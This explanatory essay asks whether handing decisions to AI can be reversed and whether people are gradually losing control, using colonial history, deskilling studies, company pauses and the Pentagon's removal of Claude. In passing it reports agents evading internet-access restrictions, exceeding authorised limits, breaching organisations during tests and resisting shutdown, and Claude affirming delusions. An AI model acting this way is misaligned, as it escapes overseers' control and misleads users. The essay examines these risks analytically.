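In this example, the slowest and fastest paces are the most dangerous. At 2% a year, the change over five years never exceeds 10 points, so nobody objects. At 30% a year, people notice within months but have less than three years to act. The AI Act will have taken more than six and a half years from its proposal until its high-risk duties apply. A government that slow could respond in time at 5% or 10% a year, but at 30% it would finish four years too late.

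People can also stop noticing the loss. Five years after the software takes over the last decision, they compare the office only with how it ran under software, so they no longer see the difference they objected to. A campaign to bring back the clerks would have to succeed before then or keep reminding people how the old office worked.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that people get used to changes in institutions as they do to changes in weather. People feel a hot day, but an applicant may not know whether a clerk or a program refused the claim, so even a fast change could go unnoticed. On the other hand, offices keep records, unions complain, newspapers investigate, and dismissed clerks remember how the work was done, so people may notice a change in institutions that they would miss in the weather.

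People can also notice a change without drawing the right conclusion from it. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that those who had experienced more record-breaking hot days in 2022 were more likely to say the days had been excessively hot. The record days had no significant effect on whether people believed in climate change.

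### Has anyone noticed, and has it slowed delegation?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still about half in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the horizon of the best models grew from minutes to hours. A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, with a jump in concern when something new appears and little reaction to steady improvement afterwards. But concern may have levelled off for other reasons, such as people trying chatbots and finding them useful.

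By 2026 some of the people building AI were calling for a slower pace. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

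After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because tests showed it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. These were real sacrifices for a company in a competitive market. But they followed particular incidents, which are easier to notice than gradual change, just as a lake that fails to freeze is easier to notice than a rising temperature.

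Delegation doesn't seem to have slowed. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose sharply between February and August, and large companies expanded their use of agents over the past year. Warnings were already common by early 2026, but they didn't stop these increases. Both increases came before Amodei's September essay, so they can't show whether it had any effect. A person can worry about AI and still delegate to it, for the reasons that apply to the ten cities and the haulage companies.

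### Fast models and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of model improvement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the much slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and reorganising their work. Electric power took decades to raise productivity much, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised labour.

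"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. It cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so infrequently that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The paper also predicts that supervising and controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, and argues that companies have commercial reasons to keep that control, since customers and courts punish those whose products fail.

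The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast because a doctor or lawyer can open a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise anything. If that is right, institutions may not see some of the delegation happening inside them. A clerk who privately asks a chatbot whether to grant a claim, and copies its answer, has delegated the decision even though the city has bought no software.

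The two sides later agreed, in a November 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon.

Both descriptions fit part of the evidence from 2026. Delegation in AI research at Anthropic grew as fast as the models improved, because no outside regulator has to approve each change and the staff are experts in the tools. A visa office has to deal with laws, appeals and old computer systems, which slow delegation. Among American businesses as a whole, even the mere use of AI has spread only gradually.

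If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most institutions, there may be years or even decades to train staff, write better contracts and pass laws. The sixteen-month delay in Brussels would then matter much less than the table of doubling times suggests. But people also get used to slow change. An office that takes thirty years to hand over its decisions hands over about 3% of them a year, and in the example above nobody would object at any point.

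Climate scientists avoid this problem by comparing each year with a fixed period, such as 1981–2010, instead of with recent memory. A city could do the same by recording how many benefit decisions its clerks made without software in 2026 and publishing that number beside each later year's count.

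## Can delegation be undone by switching the systems off?

If a city records how many decisions its clerks still make, it will know when too few are left, but that helps only if the clerks can take the others back. Software seems to make this easy, because a city can stop it in an afternoon. (Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, which would be a separate problem.)

Shutdown means stopping an AI system, while reversal means returning a delegated decision to people who can make it. If the city stops its software on Friday and nobody can assess a claim on Monday, it has shut the system down without reversing the delegation. Applicants then get no decision, which may be worse than a machine's decision for someone who is behind on the rent.

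Reversal needs several things that shutdown doesn't:

- **Trained people.** Someone has to know the rules and have applied them recently enough to do it well.
- **Records they can read.** Clerks need the applicants' documents and the reasons for past decisions in a form that makes sense without the software.
- **A working alternative.** The office needs desks, forms, phone lines and a way to send payments that doesn't run through the system it has just stopped.
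- **Legal authority.** A long contract may bind the city to its vendor, or a newer law may promise applicants an answer within a day, which only software can give.
- **Someone willing to bear the cost.** The city will have spent its savings on something else by then, and whoever benefits from that spending will object.

The rulers of Awadh could not dismiss the East India Company's troops once they had reduced their own army. Japan, however, could send its foreign engineers home because it had trained Japanese engineers to replace them.

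### An office of 100 caseworkers

Suppose a large city employs 100 caseworkers to decide benefit claims. When AI takes over the decisions, the city dismisses nobody but stops hiring. If 15% of the remaining staff leave each year, 44 are left after five years. The city then finds a serious fault in the software and switches it off. The software stops at once, but a new caseworker needs two years of training, so 44 people have to do the work of 100.

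Only 32 of those 44 will remain by the time the first recruits qualify, so the city will need 68 trained recruits to get back to 100. If recruits leave at the same rate during training, the city will have to hire 94 on the first day. After two years, the backlog will equal about 15 months of normal work for the whole office, or more if the 44 spend time teaching the recruits.

The remaining caseworkers may also be out of practice after five years of watching software decide. If this halves their speed for the first year, the backlog grows to about 17 months.

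The city could instead keep at least 60 caseworkers, replace the nine or so who leave each year, and have the team decide some claims without the software. Suppose 60% of the office's work is new claims and the rest is annual reviews of people who already receive benefits. In an emergency the office could postpone the reviews, so a team of 60 could handle every new claim from the first day.

| Staff when the city switches the software off | Share of normal work they can do at first | Backlog after two years | Backlog of new claims if the reviews wait |
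|---|---|---|---|
| 44, out of practice | 22% | 17 months | 13 months |
| 44, in practice | 44% | 15 months | 9 months |
| 60, in practice, with leavers replaced | 60% | 10 months | None |

Keeping 60 caseworkers adds little cost at first if the city would otherwise have shrunk the office by not hiring. Without hiring, the office would still have 61 caseworkers after three years, so until then the city pays extra only for trainees. After five years the office would be 16 people short of 60, and keeping those posts filled would cost £800,000 a year if each person costs £50,000. After ten years only 20 caseworkers would be left, and the extra cost would be £2 million a year. A city that would otherwise have dismissed its caseworkers at the start has to count the full £3 million a year from the first year.

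If the fault isn't urgent, the city can avoid most of the backlog by leaving the software on while the recruits train. But it pays for both the software and the recruits for two years, and applicants continue to get decisions from a system the city no longer wants. An office could find out in advance how it would cope by switching the software off for a week each year. This would be one way to follow Moon and Boudreaux's advice to measure the capacity for reversal.

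### Do people lose skills when AI does part of the work?

The assumption that people slow down when they are out of practice is the least certain part of the example. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four clinics in Poland introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so researchers could see how well the doctors did without it.

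*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, reports how often doctors found adenomas before and after AI software was introduced. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

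The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission because a hurried examination finds less.

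Two other results make loss of skill a less convincing explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. Even with the software running, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no more than they had found by themselves a few months earlier. If the software helps as much as most trials found, then the patients or the workload had probably changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

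A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing reversal, because it took the software away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
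|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. To reconcile the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, the Norwegian team suggests that doctors may rely on the software while they use it regularly and recover once it is gone. But some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

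In both countries the doctors still held the instrument and looked at the screen throughout the examination. A caseworker who hasn't opened a file in five years has had far less practice, and neither study shows how quickly she would regain her skills.

Randomised experiments have found that people do worse immediately after losing AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let half of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone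 beforehand to avoid this problem, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the people without AI.

The participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and had used the AI for only about ten minutes, so the experiments may have measured annoyance or reduced effort as much as a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews these and similar experiments and cautions that they do not establish lasting skill loss.

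The office of 100 also has to train its recruits, and AI may interfere with learning more than it erodes what people already know. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the code less well afterwards and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. In high-school mathematics, an AI tutor designed to guide students instead of giving answers largely avoided the harm to learning.

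A manager could easily overlook such gaps. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they later did without it. A city that judges its reserve of caseworkers by their output with the software running would likewise overestimate how well they could work without it.

### Companies that returned work to people

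Some companies have reversed a delegation within weeks. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system was answering calls. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer some of them. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged the situation, apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The reversal was easy because the bank still had its trained staff.

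Klarna, a Swedish payments company, waited longer to reverse its delegation and reversed less of it. In early 2024 it said an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. The AI continued to handle most enquiries. Klarna could find new agents easily because a person can learn to answer questions about late payments in weeks.

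Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in April 2023 forced many people to go back to working without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers' output on GitHub before and after they lost access. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and the programmers had always written code without it before its release. A similar block in 2026 would affect some people who had never worked without it.

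### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI found it hard to withdraw even a chatbot. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users immediately protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying users. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

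Some users had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines that relied on GPT-4o, and about 6% combined this with emotional attachment. Many users resented losing the choice more than losing the model's abilities. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones. People who post about a withdrawal are likely to be the most upset, so these shares don't apply to users in general.

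Six months later, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. Users objected again, and Fortune (2026) reported that they sent thousands of messages while Altman was a guest on a podcast. But only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still pay to use it in their own products.

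By the time OpenAI withdrew the old model a second time, most users had spent half a year with its replacement, while those who paid could still use the old one. A city that wants its caseworkers back could use a similar period of overlap. But neither withdrawal returned decisions from AI to people, because OpenAI was only replacing one model with another.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

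In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies stopped some of their own systems after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

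In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cyber evaluations with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, went further. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause covered running agents as well as models in training. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

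These pauses show that companies can shut down valuable systems quickly, even when delay is expensive. They are much weaker evidence that delegation can be reversed, because during the August pauses nobody had to do by hand what the models in training would have done, and customers kept the products they already had. The September pause could be a better test, since some of OpenAI's staff presumably had to work with older models or without agents, but the company has not published how much their work slowed down.

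### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US government's order to remove Anthropic's models from defence work is the fullest test so far of whether a large institution can stop using an AI system it depends on. The armed forces had used Claude since 2024, including for classified work. The order came after Anthropic refused to allow some lawful uses, in particular mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations its product may support.

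On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for foreign firms such as Huawei. He said Anthropic would go on serving the Pentagon for "no more than six months", according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* reports that the government's purchasing agency also ended an agreement under which civilian departments had been trying Claude.

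A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Claude from all their systems, and gave contractors the same deadline to remove it from their defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Commanders could request an exemption only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, conceded that removal would be difficult: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*).

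The Pentagon missed both deadlines. It announced only on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", more than seven months after Hegseth's order. Several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Much of this use was through the Maven targeting system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such tools are "not just plug and play".

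Technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and commanders at war had little reason to hurry to remove a tool they found useful. The BBC could not establish why the removal took so long. The claim that it is now complete also comes from the Pentagon itself.

Anthropic challenged the order in two lawsuits filed in March, arguing that the government was illegally punishing it for its views. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company on the restrictions that extended beyond the Pentagon. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude, and Anthropic can ask the full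 appeals court or the Supreme Court to reconsider (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Unlike most cities, the government had the money and the legal power to insist, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed contracts to supply the Pentagon. The case shows that a determined state can drop an AI supplier that doesn't want to go. But replacing one supplier with another leaves the work delegated to AI. Maven is still in use, and other companies' models can do what Claude did. If Maven lets about 20 people do targeting work that once took some 2,000, undoing the delegation would mean finding and training most of that workforce again, which nobody in the government proposed.

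### How long does delegation stay reversible?

The cost of reversal depends mostly on what has happened to the people who used to decide.

| Kind of delegation | What reversal takes | How long it stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| People still do the job and AI assists them, as in colonoscopy | Switching the software off, with perhaps a temporary drop in quality | As long as they keep practising |
| A company has just replaced staff, or is about to, as at the Commonwealth Bank | Keeping or rehiring them at their old wages | Probably months, until they find other work |
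| An office has let its staff decline for years | Two years of training and a long backlog, or two years of paying for both people and software | Until too few experienced staff are left to teach recruits |
| Software does work that people never did on the same scale | Doing much less of that work | Never at the current volume |

In the office of 100, about 20 experienced caseworkers remain after ten years and four after twenty. People could still take the work back then, since people once worked out how to assess claims without teachers, but it would take longer than two years. Retired caseworkers and good written records would help. Mitchell told CBS News that if people stop practising what the agents do, there may be nobody left who can fix a failure.

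Some work can't return to people. Anthropic's monitor checked a billion or more agent actions in August. If people spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers, several times its workforce. To return those decisions to people, it would have to run far fewer agents and give up much of the work they do.

Switching a system off also doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. Australia stopped relying on Robodebt's income averaging in November 2019 but was still agreeing to pay compensation nearly six years later. A government can repay money to the people it can find, but it can't bring back someone its forces killed because software chose the wrong target.

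## If people gain at every step, are they being encroached upon?

Most people who delegate something to AI are better off afterwards. A father who lets an AI agent book his children's dentist appointments saves an hour a month and can go back to phoning the surgery whenever he likes. If delegation generally works like this, the colonial comparison seems perverse, because it treats people who are being helped as if something were being taken from them.

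The objection holds for the dentist, but it depends on encroachment hurting its victims at every step. The definition requires only that resisting each step looks worse than accepting it, which a gift can achieve as well as a threat. The emperor Shah Alam, for example, gained 2.6 million rupees a year by granting the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

### Who gained in Bengal?

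In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed a theory of collaboration in an essay called "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism". He argued that most colonies had too few Europeans to collect taxes or keep order by themselves, so the Europeans made bargains with local people who could. A chief, banker or landlord received trade, protection or an office, and in return delivered revenue, labour or obedience. These collaborators also had to keep enough support among their own people to be useful, which limited what the Europeans could ask of them. When such bargains broke down, the colonial power had to use force or leave.

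The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, made a bargain of this kind. They lent to the Nawabs, handled the province's tribute and profited from its mint. They feared Siraj ud-Daula and helped to plan his overthrow in 1757. They got a friendlier Nawab, but the Company also got its own mint, which cut into their business. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the family killed in 1763 because he suspected them of siding with the English. The family's next head still did some banking for the Company until Hastings moved the treasury to Calcutta in 1772 and no longer needed him.

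Some nobles and officials did better for a time. Reza Khan earned about 900,000 rupees a year as deputy, and Clive's Persian secretary, Nabakrishna Deb, founded one of the great families of Calcutta. Peasants paid for much of this. After the famine of 1769–70, which contemporaries thought had killed a third of Bengal's people, Hastings reported that the Company had collected more land revenue in 1771 than in 1768. He wrote that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard".

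Collaborators sometimes saw the harm clearly. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues describe Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the Nawabs. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s while writing that their misgovernment was draining Bengal of its wealth.

Local leaders elsewhere also pursued their own aims. *The king's word* (Clavel, 2026) argues that Robert Charles Frederic, a Miskitu king in Central America, used contracts with foreign merchants to advance his political agenda. According to *Accounting for imperialism* (Shareel Kreshna Davie, 2000), British officials in Fiji bargained over how strictly to apply their accounting rules, which gave the high chiefs a "special immunity".

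Bührer and colleagues find Robinson's theory too focused on elites and too quick to divide everyone into colonisers and colonised. They prefer the word "cooperation", but warn that it can disguise coercion. European officials wanted statements of consent from local leaders to show rival powers and their own governments, and often obtained them by force. A signed treaty is therefore poor evidence that even the signer was willing, and no evidence that the peasants were.

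### Who gains and who pays with AI?

Some local rulers under colonialism both gained and lost from the same deal, as Mir Jafar did when he won a throne and lost control of his army. With AI, the same thing can happen to ordinary people. A junior programmer who lets an agent write her code finishes early today, but in three years she may be unable to do the work companies pay senior programmers to do. Her consent counts for more than Mir Jafar's, since nobody threatened her and the losses are mostly her own, but she may not have known about them when she agreed.

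In many cases the gains and losses fall on different people. When a haulage company switches to AI planning, its customers pay less and its planners lose their jobs. Economists often call such a change efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. A planner who isn't compensated hasn't gained from the step, even if the economy as a whole has.

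Benefit claimants usually have even less say. The city chooses the software, and an applicant can't take her claim elsewhere. Most applicants may well get faster answers, while a few lose money they were entitled to. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save money, but the people who received false debt notices had not agreed to the scheme.

When armed forces delegate the choice of targets to AI, the people who gain are entirely separate from the people who are harmed. An army that finds targets faster may lose fewer of its own soldiers, but a family living beside a wrongly chosen building gains nothing and suffers all the harm from the mistake. Armies don't ask such families for consent to air strikes planned without AI either, so AI did not create this problem. But the claim that everyone gains at every step doesn't apply to these families.

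### Can a gain weaken people's bargaining position?

Even if everyone shares in the gains, each step can change how well people do in later bargains. Suppose a government and its citizens divide what the country produces, and the citizens could produce 10 without the government. Economists often assume that each side in such a bargain gets what it could have had without the other, plus half of whatever is left.

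| | Total produced | What the government could get without the citizens | What the citizens receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| AI does some of it | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| AI does most of it | 150 | 100 | 30 |

The citizens gain from the first step but lose more than that from the second, although the country is richer after both. They gain only while the total grows by more than the amount the government could get without them does. If they judged AI by the first step, they would welcome it, and by the time their share fell, they would have less to withhold.

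The numbers are invented, and a constitution can protect people who have little to bargain with. Pensioners, for example, do no paid work and still get their pensions. But they can vote, and they live among workers who expect to retire one day.

Wages could follow a similar path. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks but collapse before it takes over the last. Losing that income would matter so much because about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century.

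Redistribution could replace the lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so the government would have economic leverage over them.

### What does research on rentier states find?

The idea that a government neglects citizens whose money it doesn't need comes from research on rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources such as oil. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for the explanation that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy, and also for other explanations, including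 that oil money pays for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Because countries with oil may differ in many other ways from countries without it, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s. They found that oil did make authoritarian governments more likely to survive once governments had taken over the industry and received the money themselves.

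An experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested one part of the argument more directly. Jonathan Weigel reported in 2020 that when a property tax campaign began in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, people there were about five percentage points more likely than people in untaxed neighbourhoods to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Taxation seems to make citizens demand more of their government, at least in a place where the state had previously taxed them very little.

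This research moderately supports the worry about AI. It suggests that governments with their own income can more easily resist pressure for democracy, but it is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would lose its institutions.

Alaska shows the value and the weakness of a share in resource income. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government spending. But when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments. Residents had no individual right to the money, but they could replace the officials who decided how much to pay.

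### Can people lose influence and stay rich?

Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people might live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make most economic decisions and a growing share of activity serves purposes unrelated to them. The more likely this is to turn into absolute disempowerment, where people can't afford necessities, the weaker the objection that people gain at every step.

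Suppose total income grows thirtyfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 10%, and AI systems, or companies run by them, spend the rest. People are then three times as rich and can buy three times as much of anything whose supply has kept up with demand. But the supply of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, people end up with a tenth of it.

People who already own land could refuse to sell, or could sell and become very rich, but tenants would be in trouble. A law could also reserve land for homes and farms. Relative disempowerment therefore doesn't have to become absolute, but preventing that would require political influence, which people would be losing at the same time.

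### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Most evidence on these questions concerns whole countries. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for people losing control of their own judgment in conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is hardly independent of the company or the debate.

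They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Deferring to somebody else doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of these three distortions.

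A transcript rarely shows what a person's real values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In severe cases Claude confirmed delusions, or users relied on it for their moral judgments or for decisions across much of their lives. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

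| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in a chart on Anthropic's website. It was close to zero in software development.

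Users generally asked for the answers they got, such as what to say to a partner or whether they had been wrong, and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

To see how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, often with signs of regret, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people have gained, particularly when they have been misled.

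Training models on these ratings might reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that developers use in training to score possible answers by how well people would like them. In 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. That is better than consistently favouring them, but it wouldn't correct the problem.

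The study can't show how many people were harmed, because it analyzed each conversation separately and most people don't return to tell Claude what happened. It covers only consumers who use Claude, and it doesn't compare Claude's advice with what a friend or a horoscope would have told the same person. Between late 2024 and late 2025, potential disempowerment became more common in the conversations that users rated, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

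The study also leaves out the effects on other people. Users often asked about someone who wasn't in the conversation, and Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. The partner might lose a relationship without having agreed to consult anyone. The study doesn't measure whether people are losing influence over governments or the economy either, so its low rates of severe cases aren't evidence against the larger thesis.

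### Would a peaceful loss of control be so bad?

Some people think humans will probably lose control gradually, but don't think this has to be a disaster. They compare humanity to the European aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but many grew richer by investing in mines, railways and factories, and they got better medicine and faster travel along with everyone else. An aristocrat who had stopped industrialisation to protect his rank might have made his own grandchildren worse off.

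On this view, people could live among much more powerful AI systems the way pensioners live among younger workers, on property that the law protects. Each of us is already helpless against the rest of society combined, and most of us don't worry about it.

Morally, the decline of the aristocracy was good partly because other people gained freedom and wealth, and their interests counted as much as an aristocrat's. If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, an impartial judge would have to count those too. Parents don't see it as a catastrophe when their children grow up and run things differently.

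The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because aristocrats lost power to people who also needed food, owned property and wanted courts to protect it. The new rulers therefore had their own reasons to keep laws that also protected the aristocrats. AI systems might have no such reasons. Aristocrats could also join the new elite, and where they couldn't, as in Russia after 1917, many lost everything. Pensioners' savings are safe only while someone enforces their claims.

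The moral argument depends on whether AI systems have interests, which nobody knows. If they have none, transferring control to them would benefit no one except perhaps their owners. If they have interests, people could take these into account without giving up control, as they can protect animals or children without obeying them.

### Mill, Pettit and the choice of comfort over control

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man who agrees to sell himself into slavery. Mill normally wanted society to respect people's choices about their own lives, because choosing something is evidence that a person finds it desirable or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so this reason for respecting his decision no longer applies. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free". He also thought that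 people should have some liberty to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money.

Mill did not extend this liberty to everyone. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in the same book he accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians if the aim was their improvement.

His argument doesn't apply to the father and his dentist appointments, since the father can change his mind. It applies better to a society that hands over its courts, food supply and army with no way to take them back. Even then, the comparison with slavery is imperfect, because a master can order a slave about all day, while people under relative disempowerment might do as they please in their private lives.

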